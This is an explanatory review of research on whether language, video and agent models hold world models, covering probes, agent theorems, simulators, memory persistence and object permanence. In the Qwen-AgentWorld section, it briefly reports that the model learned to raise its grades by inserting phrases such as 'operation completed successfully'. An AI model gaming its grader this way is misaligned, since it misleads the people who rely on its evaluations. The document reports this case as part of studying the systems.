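| 1 | 0.850 | 0.773 | 0.075 | 0.058 | 0.355 |
| 2 | 0.075 | 0.114 | 0.850 | 0.097 | 0.593 |
| 3 | 0.075 | 0.114 | 0.075 | 0.009 | 0.052 |

Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle where each corner stands for certainty about one state. The beliefs after all possible sequences of letters form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

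Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on the letters, then fitted a linear regression from the 64 numbers in its final residual stream to the three correct beliefs. For the text "AB", this regression should send the activation at "B" to a point near (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). Across all sequences, the predicted points reproduced the fractal, which emerged gradually during training. The fractal also appeared when they fitted the regression on a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the regression sent every activation to the centre of the triangle.

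In this process, however, the correct probabilities for the next letter determine the beliefs, so a network that predicts well will almost certainly contain them. A second process is a better test. It prints two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but the first is still needed to predict the third.

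An ideal observer who starts without knowing where the second process is in its cycle can have 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Shai and colleagues could read all 36 from the network, but only by combining the activations of every layer. The distances between the beliefs they read out matched the distances between the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-bit predictions. So the network distinguished between situations that have the same next-bit prediction but differ in what follows.

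These beliefs change as the hidden process moves on, so on Andreas's scale they go beyond a map and resemble an orrery that sets itself to the right position. But the text contained no actions, so the experiment couldn't show whether a network can represent what would happen if someone interfered with the process. Shai and colleagues also did not test whether the network computes each belief from the previous one, and their processes had at most five states. For a board game, storing a probability for every possible position would take more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a network would have to compress the probabilities.

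### Recovering a transition function from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves, without looking inside any network, that any agent good enough at a wide range of goals must contain an approximate transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after an action.

The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states, fixed transition probabilities and at least two actions, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the current state in full and always makes the same choice given the same goal and history. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, or at least 90 per cent of it if δ is 0.1.

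To recover the probabilities, a researcher in effect offers the agent bets. Suppose the researcher wants to know how often the robot vacuum cleaner gets from the hall to the kitchen when it moves left. The true probability is 0.9, because of the rug. The robot starts in the study, and its goal is either to move left first and then reach the kitchen in at most k of ten attempts from the hall, or to move right first and then reach it in more than k. The robot can't change the odds of an attempt, so it should choose the likelier option, and its first move shows which one it chose.

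| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.07 | 0.93 | Right |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.74 | Right |
| 9 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Left |

The researcher repeats the question for each value of k. A perfect robot switches from right to left at k = 9, which suggests a probability of about 9/10. The same procedure works for every other combination of state, action and next state. An imperfect robot may switch slightly too early or too late, so the estimate has an error. If P is the true probability, Richens and colleagues prove that

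error ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

A goal of ten attempts has 21 sub-goals, with two for each attempt and one for the opening move. With δ = 0.1, the error for the rug is at most 0.1 over ten attempts and at most 0.01 over a thousand. A long goal keeps the error small even for a much weaker agent. With δ = 0.9, the agent is guaranteed only a tenth of the best possible chance of success, but the error over a thousand attempts is still at most 0.03.

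Richens and colleagues prove an exception for agents that consider only the next step, whose choices need not contain any information about the probabilities of different outcomes. To reach the kitchen from the hall in one move, for example, the robot only has to know that left is the best action. It would choose left whether the rug stopped it one time in ten or nine times in ten.

They also tested a version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and the error was smaller for agents that could handle longer goals, falling at about the rate the formula predicts.

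### Why the theorem may not cover a language model

A language model that has only been pre-trained predicts text and has no goals to succeed at. A chatbot that uses tools does act, but the theorem applies only if its performance on long goals stays within a fixed fraction of the best possible. Success at many useful tasks doesn't establish this, because those tasks may not include the ones that reveal a particular probability. The theorem can still apply to a chatbot that often fails, but it guarantees nothing about one that has no chance at some of the goals the best agent could achieve. Such a chatbot might have no world model, or it might have a good one and plan badly.

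The theorem's assumptions about the environment are also a problem, because a user's computer has far too many states to list and the chatbot sees only part of it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that make random choices and to environments they see only in part. But the goals in this version still refer to hidden states, so an agent can achieve one without knowing it. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. The proof also depends on agents having unlimited time, since the best strategy for its goals is to place the right bet and then wander at random.

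Even where the theorem applies, it concerns only the information in an agent's choices. A huge look-up table with the right action for every goal and history would satisfy it, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg do not count such a table as a world model. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they do not show that an agent uses the model for planning or anything else. Their result is therefore not evidence that language models predict effects step by step in words or simulate them in their activations.

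It also does not provide everything Mitchell asks for in a causal model. Richens and colleagues note that a transition function usually does not determine which of two simultaneous changes caused the other. If air pressure and a barometer's reading always fell in the same step, an agent could know the probability of both falling without knowing which causes the other.

### Language models as simulators

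One can describe a situation and an action to a language model and ask what would happen, without looking for a hidden transition function. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) gives several examples of systems that plan this way, including WebDreamer, which works on web pages. Predicting the effect of an action first is useful when the action might be impossible to undo. On a shopping site, for example, if the model predicts that clicking "Buy now" charges the card immediately, the agent can look for the delivery costs before clicking.

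Training on ordinary text gives a language model some knowledge of what buttons and commands do. When the text records actions and their results, predicting the next token after an action also means predicting the action's effect. *From Word to World* (2025) describes language models trained on such records from text-based environments. These models kept track of the situation over many turns and helped agents make safer decisions. The gains depended on how complex the environment was and how well the training data covered the agent's behaviour.

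Coverage matters because records show what happened when particular people chose to act. Suppose that experienced administrators delete a certain folder only after making a backup. The deletion never does harm in their records, so a model trained on them might predict that it is harmless for everyone. This is another case of the barometer problem. A planner needs to predict what the deletion would do if the agent chose it now, without a backup.

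The most ambitious of these simulators is *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team. It covers terminals, software projects, search engines, tool calls, websites, Android phones and desktop computers, and represents the screens of the last three as structured text. The larger of its two versions has 397 billion weights. The model receives instructions, sometimes with a description of the starting state, followed by all the actions and observations so far, then writes a long chain of reasoning and predicts the next observation. In one example, an agent runs a Python script, and the model has to reason about the size of the data to predict that the program will run out of memory.

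The Qwen team used more than ten million recorded interactions and trained the model in three stages. It first learned to predict observations directly, then to reason before predicting, and finally received rewards for good predictions. For phones, websites and desktops, the team removed turns in which the screen did not change, because they would have taught the model to copy the previous screen whatever the agent did. A simulator that only copied would often be right and could appear better than it is, much like a predictor that assumed no beaker ever changes in Andreas's experiment.

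To measure accuracy, the team recorded what happened when five leading models worked on tasks from nine established benchmarks. A language model then compared each prediction with the real observation and graded its format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and overall quality. The team reports that Qwen-AgentWorld clearly outperformed existing leading models. However, these grades measure how good a prediction seems to the grading model, which can overrate it. During training, Qwen-AgentWorld learned to raise its grades by inserting remarks such as "operation completed successfully", and the team had to add automatic checks against this. Factual accuracy improved the most during training but remained the lowest grade.

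Agents also gained more from training in simulated environments than from training in real ones alone. This is good evidence that the simulator is useful but weaker evidence that it is accurate, because an agent may improve from harder practice even where the simulator is wrong about details. For example, the team could tell the simulator to return incomplete search results so that the agent had to take extra steps. In another experiment, an agent did better on seven benchmarks when it first learned to predict observations itself, so learning about the effects of actions seems to help a model choose them.

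*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to predict the outcomes of research experiments. The model's weights stay fixed, and it bases its predictions on records of real experiments in its context window. The system actually runs a few of the highest-rated proposals and adds their results to the records. These results are an important correction because a planner picks the actions with the best predicted outcomes, including those whose outcomes the model overestimates.

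These systems contradict the broadest claims about what language models lack. In *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) write that language models have limited capacity for causal reasoning and struggle to plan over long horizons, and contrast these models with world models that predict the consequences of actions. A suitably trained language model now makes such predictions too, in environments that text can describe. But Qwen-AgentWorld makes them in words, after written reasoning, so its success doesn't show whether its activations contain the next state before it starts writing.

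### Pulleys

Physical questions are harder to answer from records of commands. In *LLMs have "mental" models*, Robertson and Wolff (2025) gave language models diagrams of pulley systems and asked for each system's mechanical advantage, the factor by which it multiplies the force of a pull. For example, if four sections of rope share a load of 100 kilograms, lifting it takes the force needed to lift 25 kilograms, ignoring friction.

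The models' exact answers were only slightly better than chance, but their estimates rose and fell with the true values. The estimates depended on the number of ropes and pulleys but not on irrelevant features such as rope thickness or ceiling height. Counting the ropes and pulleys would produce the same pattern without any simulation, because systems with more of them usually have a larger mechanical advantage.

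A second study was designed so that such a rule would fail. It paired a working system with a fake one whose parts were not connected. In 84 per cent of cases, the models chose the working system as having the greater mechanical advantage. But in their explanations, they tended to assume that both systems were connected and then counted the ropes that supported the load.

Robertson and Wolff conclude that the models may contain a latent world model that is separate from the reasoning they write down. The models would then be simulating in their activations without predicting in words, the reverse of what Qwen-AgentWorld demonstrates. But the experiment measured only answers, and a simpler explanation is that a model might prefer a connected diagram because it looks more like the ones in textbooks. The task is also a weak test of prediction, because it uses a fixed arrangement in which nobody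 pulls the rope. A better question would be which way the load moves if someone cuts a particular section of the rope. The models tested were from 2025 or earlier, so their scores don't show how well current models would do.

### What would have happened otherwise

Answering a counterfactual question requires more than prediction, because a model has to work out what would have happened if one thing had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Suppose a download fails because the disk is full, and someone asks whether it would have succeeded if the user had first deleted a two-gigabyte video. The model has to infer from the failure how much space was missing, then simulate the download again with the video deleted.

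Qwen-AgentWorld can simulate a computer under conditions that the user chooses, but one of the team's examples does not test counterfactual prediction because the instructions include the outcome. They specify a machine with only two gigabytes of free disk space and a command that installs a large software package. They also state that the download should finish, that unpacking should then fail, and which error message should appear. The model only has to write a convincing transcript of these events, which is useful for training agents.

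In the orbit experiment, a network predicted the paths of planets almost perfectly, but its predictions of the forces were nonsense. A model can predict the usual course of events well and still have no basis for predicting how the planets would have moved if the Sun had been heavier.

### Looking for a simulator in the activations

A language model runs all its layers again for every new token, so writing the steps down gives it much more computation. It might therefore solve a ten-step task in words that it could not solve in a single pass. A correct answer without written steps does not prove that the model simulated the steps internally. CodeLlama, for example, answered questions about boxes by collecting the relevant objects in parallel, without working through the changes in order.

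The cleanest experiment would add actions to the one by Shai and colleagues. Researchers could train a small transformer on logs of the vacuum cleaner's moves and sensor readings. When the robot is in the hall and the next token is "left", the correct belief changes to 0.9 for the kitchen and 0.1 for the hall before any new reading arrives. A probe should find these probabilities in the activation at "left". The researchers could then edit an earlier activation to represent the robot as being in the study, and the belief after "left" should shift to the hall. If both the probe and the edit also worked for move sequences that were rare in training, the network would contain a transition function and use it.

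A test of a large language model should use a new environment, so that the model can't answer from memory. The prompt could give the rules of an invented machine with a few buttons and ask which light is on after someone presses three of them. The model would have to answer in one word, without writing out its reasoning. Researchers would look in the model's activations for the machine's state after the second press and replace it with another state. If the answer changed to whatever the third press would produce from the new state, the model would be simulating the machine in its activations. A model that succeeded only when it could write out the steps would be relying on the written text to make its prediction.

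Researchers could also use the betting method of Richens and colleagues to test agents built on language models. They could offer an agent either-or goals in a small environment, recover the probabilities its choices imply, and compare these with the probabilities it gives when asked directly. If its choices implied that the rug stops the robot one time in ten, but it wrote that this happens half the time, its written predictions would not be the ones that guide its actions.

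## What a language model keeps track of, and for how long

Suppose a user tells a chatbot, "The key is in the blue drawer," and later asks where the key is. The chatbot can answer only if some record of the sentence still exists and reaches the computation that produces the answer. That record can be in any of five places.

### Five places for one fact

| Place | When the record ends | What disappears |
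|---|---|---|
| Activations of a single computation | When the network has produced the next token | Anything that affected neither the KV cache nor the chosen word |
| KV cache | When software clears the conversation from memory | Only computing time, if the text remains |
| Text in the context window | When the conversation ends or grows too long | The wording, and every detail that a summary omits |
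| Memory file | When someone deletes or overwrites it | Whatever the system noted there and nowhere else |
| Weights, after retraining on the sentence | When later training overwrites them | The fact, and possibly others that the training disturbs |

If software drops the vectors for old tokens from the cache to save memory and doesn't recompute them, the network can no longer use the sentence that mentions the drawer, even though the user can still read it on the screen.

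When a conversation outgrows the context window, some systems replace its beginning with a summary, which can also lose details. If the user said the key was in the blue drawer, the summary might include only that the user explained where the key was. A memory file keeps the location if the system wrote it down, and it outlasts the conversation, but it will still list the blue drawer after someone has moved the key.

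The cache adds no information beyond what is in the text and the weights, so anything a model is supposed to remember without stating it is a harder case than the key, which the user mentioned in the text.

### A number nobody wrote down

A person can think of a number between 1 and 10 and answer questions about it without saying the number aloud. In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether 17 language models, the newest from April 2025, can do the same. They define latent state persistence as the ability to hold and manipulate a value over several steps without writing it down.

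In their first test, the user asks the model to think of a number, the model replies that it has one, and the user then asks, for example, "Is the number you're thinking of 4?" The researchers asked about each of ten numbers in 200 separate conversations. If a model always had exactly one number in mind and answered honestly, the shares of "yes" for the ten numbers would add up to 1. For example, a model that thought of 7 in 60 per cent of conversations and of 3 in the rest would have shares of 0.6 for 7, 0.4 for 3 and 0 for the other numbers.

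Eleven of the 17 models had totals of 0.05 or less, so they denied almost every number. A few came close to 1, including one version of GPT-4o with 1.085. But that version's total was 2.18 when it had to choose from three numbers and 0.08 with twenty, so its good result with ten was probably a coincidence. Reasoning models weren't reliably better. DeepSeek-R1's total was 0.64, and OpenAI's o4-mini's was 0.03.

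The way transformers work explains much of this. The only random step is the software's choice of each token, and the reply "I've thought of a number" has the same wording whatever the number is. If the preceding text is the same, the cache after that reply can't contain 7 in one conversation and 3 in another. A model could still pass by using 7 every time, because the text and the weights would then determine its number, but most of these models didn't do that.

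Another test is a number trick. The user asks the model to think of four numbers, say 3, 8, 5 and 2, and to repeat them, which gives 3 8 5 2 3 8 5 2. The model moves the first number to the end, which gives 8 5 2 3 8 5 2 3, so the fourth and eighth numbers match. It then moves the first three numbers into the middle, which leaves one 3 at the front and the other at the end. It sets the front 3 aside, and the remaining steps eliminate every other number except the 3 at the end. A model that has carried out all the steps will name the same number twice when the user asks for the number it set aside and the one that is left.

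Without written reasoning, Llama 3.1 405B did this in 39 of 150 trials, and no other model did it in more than 20. With written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 went from 4 successes to 48, and one version of GPT-4o went from 3 to 31. Among the models trained to reason in writing, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in all 150 trials and o3-mini in 145, but o4-mini in only 54.

Even the perfect score isn't evidence that anything persisted, because a reasoning model can invent four numbers when it reaches the final question and work through the whole routine then. Huang and colleagues therefore describe written reasoning as a way around the missing ability. A model can also pass without doing the steps by giving the same favoured number twice, and about two-thirds of the correct answers from o1-mini and o4-mini were 7.

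### Hangman with a private note

In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) prove that the problem is unavoidable for a model that sees only the public conversation. Suppose the board shows "_ a _ e" and the player guesses K. The answer must be yes if the secret word is "cake" and no if it is "game". The conversation so far is the same in both cases, so the model gives each answer with the same probability in both and must sometimes be wrong. The proof assumes that either word could be the secret, so it doesn't apply to a model that always chooses "cake" after a particular opening message.

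A reasoning model can pick a word in its hidden reasoning, but standard chat software discards that reasoning before the next turn. Baldelli and colleagues compared this setup with several alternatives. After four turns, they copied the conversation several times. In one copy they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others they named one of five words that fitted the board and asked whether it was the secret. The model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and rejected the rest. The table gives the percentage of 50 games each model passed.

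| What the model can read | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public conversation only | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Conversation and the memory store Mem0 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Conversation and all its earlier reasoning | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Conversation and a private note it rewrites each turn | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |

Three other memory stores also scored 14 per cent or less. These stores save and retrieve facts from the conversation, where the secret word never appeared. The private note usually took up fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth of what the full reasoning needed. The note worked best when software made the model update it on every turn. When updating was optional, Qwen3 32B's score fell from 92 to 12.

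In a second game, the model played a patient with a hidden illness so that a medical student could practise diagnosis. The note raised GPT-OSS 120B's score from 26 to 96 per cent, but Qwen3 32B's only from 12 to 18, partly because Qwen3 tended to reveal the illness.

Baldelli and colleagues also found the Hangman failure in the ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude interfaces of late 2025. A developer can fix it without a new kind of network, by saving a few words and showing them to the model again. The experiments support Huang and colleagues' claim that the models don't hold such values without writing them down, but they give less support to the idea that systems built on these models can't hold them at all.

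### Long conversations

A record in the context window is useful only if the network finds it and applies it correctly. In the remaining test by Huang and colleagues, this becomes harder as the conversation grows. The model claims to have an object in mind and answers up to 250 questions comparing that object with others. If it answers that the object is heavier than an elephant and later that the object is lighter than a cat, no object fits both answers, and the trial ends.

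GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself after 41 questions on average and never reached the end of the 250. GPT-4o lasted 75 questions on average and completed 13.5 per cent of its trials. Huang and colleagues attribute the contradictions mainly to the lack of a stable object in the model's memory. But when they named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings by size, weight and other properties, GPT-4o still completed only 27.5 per cent of its trials. Most of its failures must therefore have another cause, such as misreading a ranking or an occasional slip over so many questions.

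Agents have to keep track of longer records with more changes in them. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) describes TRIP-Bench, a benchmark that gives agents tasks with up to 15 user turns, more than 150 tool calls and 200,000 tokens. Agents succeeded in at most half of the easy tasks and in fewer than a tenth of the hardest. The scores also depend on planning and tool use, so they don't measure how often an agent lost track of a fact. Upreti and colleagues propose testing memory separately by inserting facts that contradict later inputs, varying how long it is before an agent needs a fact, and extending the session beyond the context window.

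### Files and retraining

Once a conversation has ended, a memory file can restore the fact about the key, but only if the software loads the right part of the file. Many systems search for notes that resemble the current question. "How do I get into the shed?" doesn't resemble "The key is in the blue drawer," so the search may miss the only note that would help. The agent also has to reconcile old notes with new observations. Upreti and colleagues point out that an agent with an adequate memory store can still score badly because it fails to reconcile them.

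Retraining removes the need to search, but it is unreliable for individual facts. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on short passages and then asked it questions about them without showing it the passages again. Training directly on a passage raised accuracy only from 32.7 to 33.5 per cent. Once the model had learned which kinds of notes helped, writing out a passage's implications and training on those raised accuracy to 47 per cent. The model also got worse at answering questions about earlier passages as the researchers trained it on new ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

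This suggests that a single sentence about a drawer would be hard to add to a model's weights and harder to correct when the key moved. It makes sense for current systems to rely on text and files for facts that change every day. Weights are better suited to knowledge that appears in many texts, such as what keys are for.

### Looking away in a generated world

Video systems face the same problem when the camera turns away from an object. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) report that the worlds generated by Google DeepMind's Genie 3 stay largely consistent for several minutes, and that its visual memory reaches back up to one minute. In their example, a row of trees looks the same each time it comes back into view. Google DeepMind (2024) had claimed that Genie 2 could keep a world consistent for up to a minute.

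These are the developer's own claims. Trees are also an easy case because they don't change while the user looks elsewhere, so copying the earlier frames is enough to show them correctly. A burning candle is harder, because it should be shorter when the camera returns.

In *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested such changes in 9,600 videos from 23 models, not including Genie 3. In one scene, a cat is about to jump onto a bed when the camera turns away. When the camera turns back, the cat should be on the bed. The models typically showed the object as it was when it left the view. Some hardly moved the camera, so the problem didn't arise, and only 2,073 videos showed an object leaving the view and returning clearly enough to judge.

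The three models that brought objects back most often scored between 0.62 and 0.66 for the object's state on its return. The score is an AI grader's average confidence that the video shows what it should, not the share of videos that were right. A larger version of the Wan model scored slightly lower than a smaller one, at 0.62 against 0.66. Events were hardest when an object changed without moving, for instance by folding or tipping over. Gen3C keeps a three-dimensional record of the scene's surfaces, which can't include a change that happened off camera. It scored 0.71 for objects that had moved and 0.56 for those that had changed in place.

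*MemoBench* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 360 clips of processes such as someone pouring powder. It measured how reliably a recognisable version of the object reappeared, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best of ten models scored 0.58. The measure is lenient, because the object can be in the wrong state and still count. LTX-Video also gained from keeping the camera almost still.

Developers can improve such results by training for them. *WorldCraft* (2026) describes a system that kept track of a moved object through up to four video segments in which the object was out of sight. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) released 1.5 million training examples for this purpose and a 300-question test.

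### A ball behind a screen

LeCun's preferred architecture, the JEPA, doesn't generate pictures, so researchers have to look for hidden objects in its embeddings. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, did this for V-JEPA 2, which learned from video to predict the embeddings of missing regions. They showed the network a ball rolling across a scene, then withheld the strip of the image that contained its path. For each scene, they checked whether the network's prediction for the strip was closer to a complete version in which the ball rolled on or to one in which it vanished.

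When the ball disappeared, the medium-sized network's prediction was closer to the version with the ball than to the one without it in 92 per cent of scenes. About a quarter of a second later, this had fallen to zero. The prediction still differed from the one for scenes without a ball, so a weak trace of the ball remained. The network did better with a stationary ball, which it kept in 41 per cent of scenes on average. It also kept the moving ball for 1.1 seconds when the researchers hid most of the surrounding image too, as in its original training.

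The loss occurred in the part of V-JEPA 2 that makes predictions. After a box closed over the ball, a linear probe could still tell what was inside from the encoder's activations throughout the 3.5-second test. Half a second after the box closed, the same probe found the ball in only 2 per cent of the predictions. As with the one-layer Othello networks, information that a researcher could read made little difference to the output. Xie and Alanwar didn't test the version of V-JEPA 2 that plans robot actions.

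Cosmos, an Nvidia video model that predicts one token after another, did better in one respect. It predicted that a ball would still be in a closed box more than two seconds later if the box had stayed in place, but not if the box had moved. Neither system showed the ability of an infant who expects a toy to travel with its bucket.

The usual benchmarks would not have revealed this. IntPhys, from 2019, pairs possible videos with impossible ones, and a model passes if its prediction error is larger for the impossible one. V-JEPA 2 has scored 87.2 per cent and Cosmos 85.4. In Xie and Alanwar's own version of the test, training on balls in boxes raised V-JEPA 2's score from 84.2 to 93.3 per cent, but training on scenes in which nothing moved raised it to 93.8, so a higher score isn't good evidence of object permanence.

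IntPhys 2, which Florian Bordes and colleagues published in 2025, uses more complex scenes to test permanence and three related principles. Most models tested scored close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, while people scored almost perfectly. Newer models may have narrowed the gap, but the comparison shows how much easier the first benchmark was.

Training can also produce the opposite mistake, where a network predicts an object that isn't there. After 3,000 training steps on balls in boxes, Xie and Alanwar's network always predicted that the ball was in the box. In a separate test, it kept predicting a hidden ball for more than a second even when later frames showed that the ball was gone.

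### A person who forms no lasting memories

Zidan and colleagues write that language models generally lack persistent representations of the state of the world, and give this as one reason to build world models instead. *WorldFoundry* (2026) makes persistent state the first stage of a world model, before prediction and interaction. How hard such a condition is to meet depends on how long the state has to last.

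In 1953 a surgeon removed most of the hippocampus from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Molaison, who was 27, could form almost no lasting memories of events afterwards. He would forget a conversation within minutes. But he could still hold a conversation, solve crosswords, and find his way around a kitchen, and he knew that a dropped cup would fall. It would be odd to say he had no world model. If he had one, then a world model doesn't require the ability to form lasting new memories, and the fact that a chatbot starts each conversation from nothing doesn't by itself show that it lacks one.

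Molaison's case doesn't count against requiring information to persist for shorter periods, because he could retain it that long. The psychologist Brenda Milner once asked him to remember the number 584. He remembered it for fifteen minutes by repeating a scheme of sums to himself, then forgot it soon after his attention shifted. In this respect he resembled a model that can reread its own reasoning. He could presumably also keep track of a key behind a screen for a few seconds, which V-JEPA 2 did not do with a rolling ball.

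His amnesia was not total either. Years after the operation, he could draw an accurate floor plan of the house he had moved into, so he had formed some lasting spatial knowledge. The brain damage that causes amnesia may also impair imagination. In 2007, Demis Hassabis and colleagues asked five patients with hippocampal damage to imagine new scenes, such as a day on a beach, and four of them gave fragmented descriptions without a coherent layout. Other researchers have found patients who could imagine the future normally, so it remains uncertain whether the ability to simulate depends on the same brain structure as lasting memory.

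Someone who wants to keep the demand can reply that Molaison had a body and that his brain kept working between sentences. If a ball rolled behind a sofa, his expectation of where it would come out could develop while he waited. A language model computes nothing between messages, so if a user writes that the kettle is on and comes back an hour later, the cache is unchanged.

This difference is real, but it doesn't settle whether the model has a world model. Prediction only requires the state to be right when the system needs it. If the second message includes the time, the model can work out that the water has boiled and begun to cool. By the same standard, a video model could pass the test of the cat on the bed by computing the jump only when the camera returned. A system would fail without a clock, as might a person who had just woken up.

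Molaison's body also helped him because he could open the drawer and look, so he often didn't need to remember what was inside. An agent with tools can do something similar when it lists the files in a folder instead of trusting its notes. Both still need a model to know where to look and what to expect. The reply from embodiment therefore does more to explain how Molaison managed without lasting memories than to explain why a system without a body could not have a world model.

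### Whether the file is part of the model

In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes the address of a museum in a notebook. They argued that because Otto always carries the notebook, consults it easily and trusts what it says, it does for him what memory does for other people, and the address is therefore among his beliefs.

By this standard, the private note in the Hangman experiments is a good candidate for part of the player, because software showed it to the model on every turn. A large store that returns the right entry only when a search succeeds is a weaker candidate. Upreti and colleagues use a broader criterion, counting a record as part of an agent's world model if the agent can use it to choose, verify or revise later actions.

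Huang and colleagues object that external stores turn a question about internal state into ordinary text processing. They compare this to arithmetic, which schools still teach although every pupil could use a calculator. The objection is fair as a point about what a network can do unaided, but it is hard to define "the model" in a way that excludes a memory file and still includes everything else people attribute to the model. If "the model" means only the weights, then no conversation ever changes it, and it excludes even Othello-GPT's representation of the board, which is in the activations. If it includes the activations, those depend on text that the software stores and feeds back, and a memory file reaches the network in the same way.

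The file only stores a record, which the network reads to make predictions. So it is most accurate to attribute the lasting record to the whole system and the predictions to the network.

This distinction matters for fixing failures. In *Persistent Computational State*, Lin (2026) argues that some of the forgetting seen in video model benchmarks comes from the software that runs the models, not the models themselves. This software often discards a model's internal state at the end of each request because its designers assume the system can recompute it. The system can recompute a language model's cache but, Lin argues, not everything a video world needs. Other developers deliberately keep the record of the world's state outside the network. In *WorldRuler* (2026), explicit rules update the state of each object, and the video generator has to draw the result.

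### Removing one record at a time

Experiments could settle much of this disagreement. A researcher could tell an agent about the blue drawer, then delete the cache, the text, the file or the retrained weights, one at a time and in combination. After each deletion, the agent would answer questions that require more than repeating the sentence, such as where the key is after Anna carries the drawer to the attic. The researcher could also change a single record, such as by writing "red drawer" in the file, and check whether all the agent's later actions followed the change. These tests would show which record the system relies on, although people could still disagree about whether to call that record part of the model.

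Latent state persistence needs a different test, because a model's hidden choice can differ between conversations only if the text differs. Researchers could train a model to play Hangman without writing its secret word in a private note, and to derive the word from the random wording of its own first reply. A player who didn't know the rule couldn't guess the word. If a probe could read the word from the cache immediately after that reply, and changing the word in the cache changed all the later answers, transformers would be capable of keeping a secret word without writing it down, and the failures so far would be due to training.

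The best test for video systems would use the burning candle. In Genie 3 or a newer system, researchers could turn the camera away for two seconds, twenty seconds and five minutes, then compare the candle's height after each gap with people's predictions. A system that copies old frames would show the same candle every time, and one that generates the scene from scratch would show candles of arbitrary heights. Only a system that stores and updates the candle's state would shorten it by the right amount after each gap.

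## How the term should be defined

Two researchers can agree about what a language model stores and how the network uses it, and still disagree about whether it has a world model. One way to settle this is to adopt a minimal condition, like the one Li, Viégas and Wattenberg set, that a simple function can extract a simplified version of the world from the activations. Another is to adopt a demanding condition, such as LeCun's requirement that the system predict the effects of actions, or Mitchell's that it contain a compressed causal model that one can run forward. A third is to describe what each model can do without deciding whether it has a world model.

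### Structure that guides behaviour

In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) start from human minds and define world models as causal abstractions that preserve the structure of things and processes in the real world. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* gives a version of this definition that also requires the representations to be "behaviorally efficacious", meaning that they help the system do something.

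Yildirim and Paul ask whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. People can answer by imagining how the objects would respond to forces. A language model might answer by comparing how plausible the two phrases are as text. GPT-4 chose the ball on the box in all ten trials, but when Yildirim and Paul wrote "sphere" and "cube" instead, it gave the opposite answer in eight out of ten. GPT-4 is an old model, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but it shows how changing two words can help distinguish the two ways of answering. Yildirim and Paul call success at such tasks "instrumental knowledge", and knowledge that draws on a world model "worldly knowledge".

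Yildirim and Paul expect language models to have worldly knowledge to varying degrees. A detailed physical simulation can take as much computation as a language model, and most tasks don't need one, so it makes sense for a system to model the world only as precisely as the task requires. This makes a partial world model normal. The definition covers mental maps of places, which Yildirim and Paul include among their examples, but it doesn't specify how much structure a representation has to preserve.

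### The physical world with limited resources

A team at Shanghai AI Laboratory proposed a narrower definition in July 2026. In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), a world model is a compressed model of how states of the physical world change, built with finite computational resources. The team adds three properties:

- It handles every kind of sensory data, not only text or images.
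- It combines data that arrive at different rates, such as thirty camera frames a second and one temperature reading a minute.
- It works from a local view, although events outside that view keep affecting what happens inside it.

The team thinks a world model should primarily work out what is happening and why, and that prediction is mainly a way to test and improve this understanding. A video generator that produces convincing film can still guide a robot poorly if it loses track of hidden objects, while a system that draws bad pictures may contain exactly the state the robot needs.

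This is too narrow as a definition of the general term. Othello-GPT learned from simulated games, so its world isn't physical, and Mitchell points out that people also form models of imaginary worlds, such as those of science fiction. A system can also meet the definition but lack one of the three properties. The network that predicted planetary orbits, for example, compressed physical changes of state but received only coordinates, so it lacks the first property. Read strictly, that property would also exclude a person born blind. The proposal works better as a specification for the system the team wants to build.

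### A language model whose world is text

In the opinion paper *From Tokens to States*, Dubois (2026) argues that every language model is already a world model of a very restricted kind. He applies the definition of a world model from reinforcement learning. The state is the text so far, the only action is to choose a token, and the transition function adds that token to the end. If the state is "The key is in the blue" and the action is "drawer", the next state is certain to be "The key is in the blue drawer".

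The argument is formally correct, but it makes the term almost empty. Ordinary software appends the token, so the network doesn't have to learn the transition function. A program that chose every word at random would have the same states, actions and transitions. Dubois acknowledges that the transition is trivial and that only the way the model chooses tokens is interesting. He cites the board in Othello-GPT and the map in Llama 2 to show that language models represent more than text, but those are states of a different world from the one in his formal argument.

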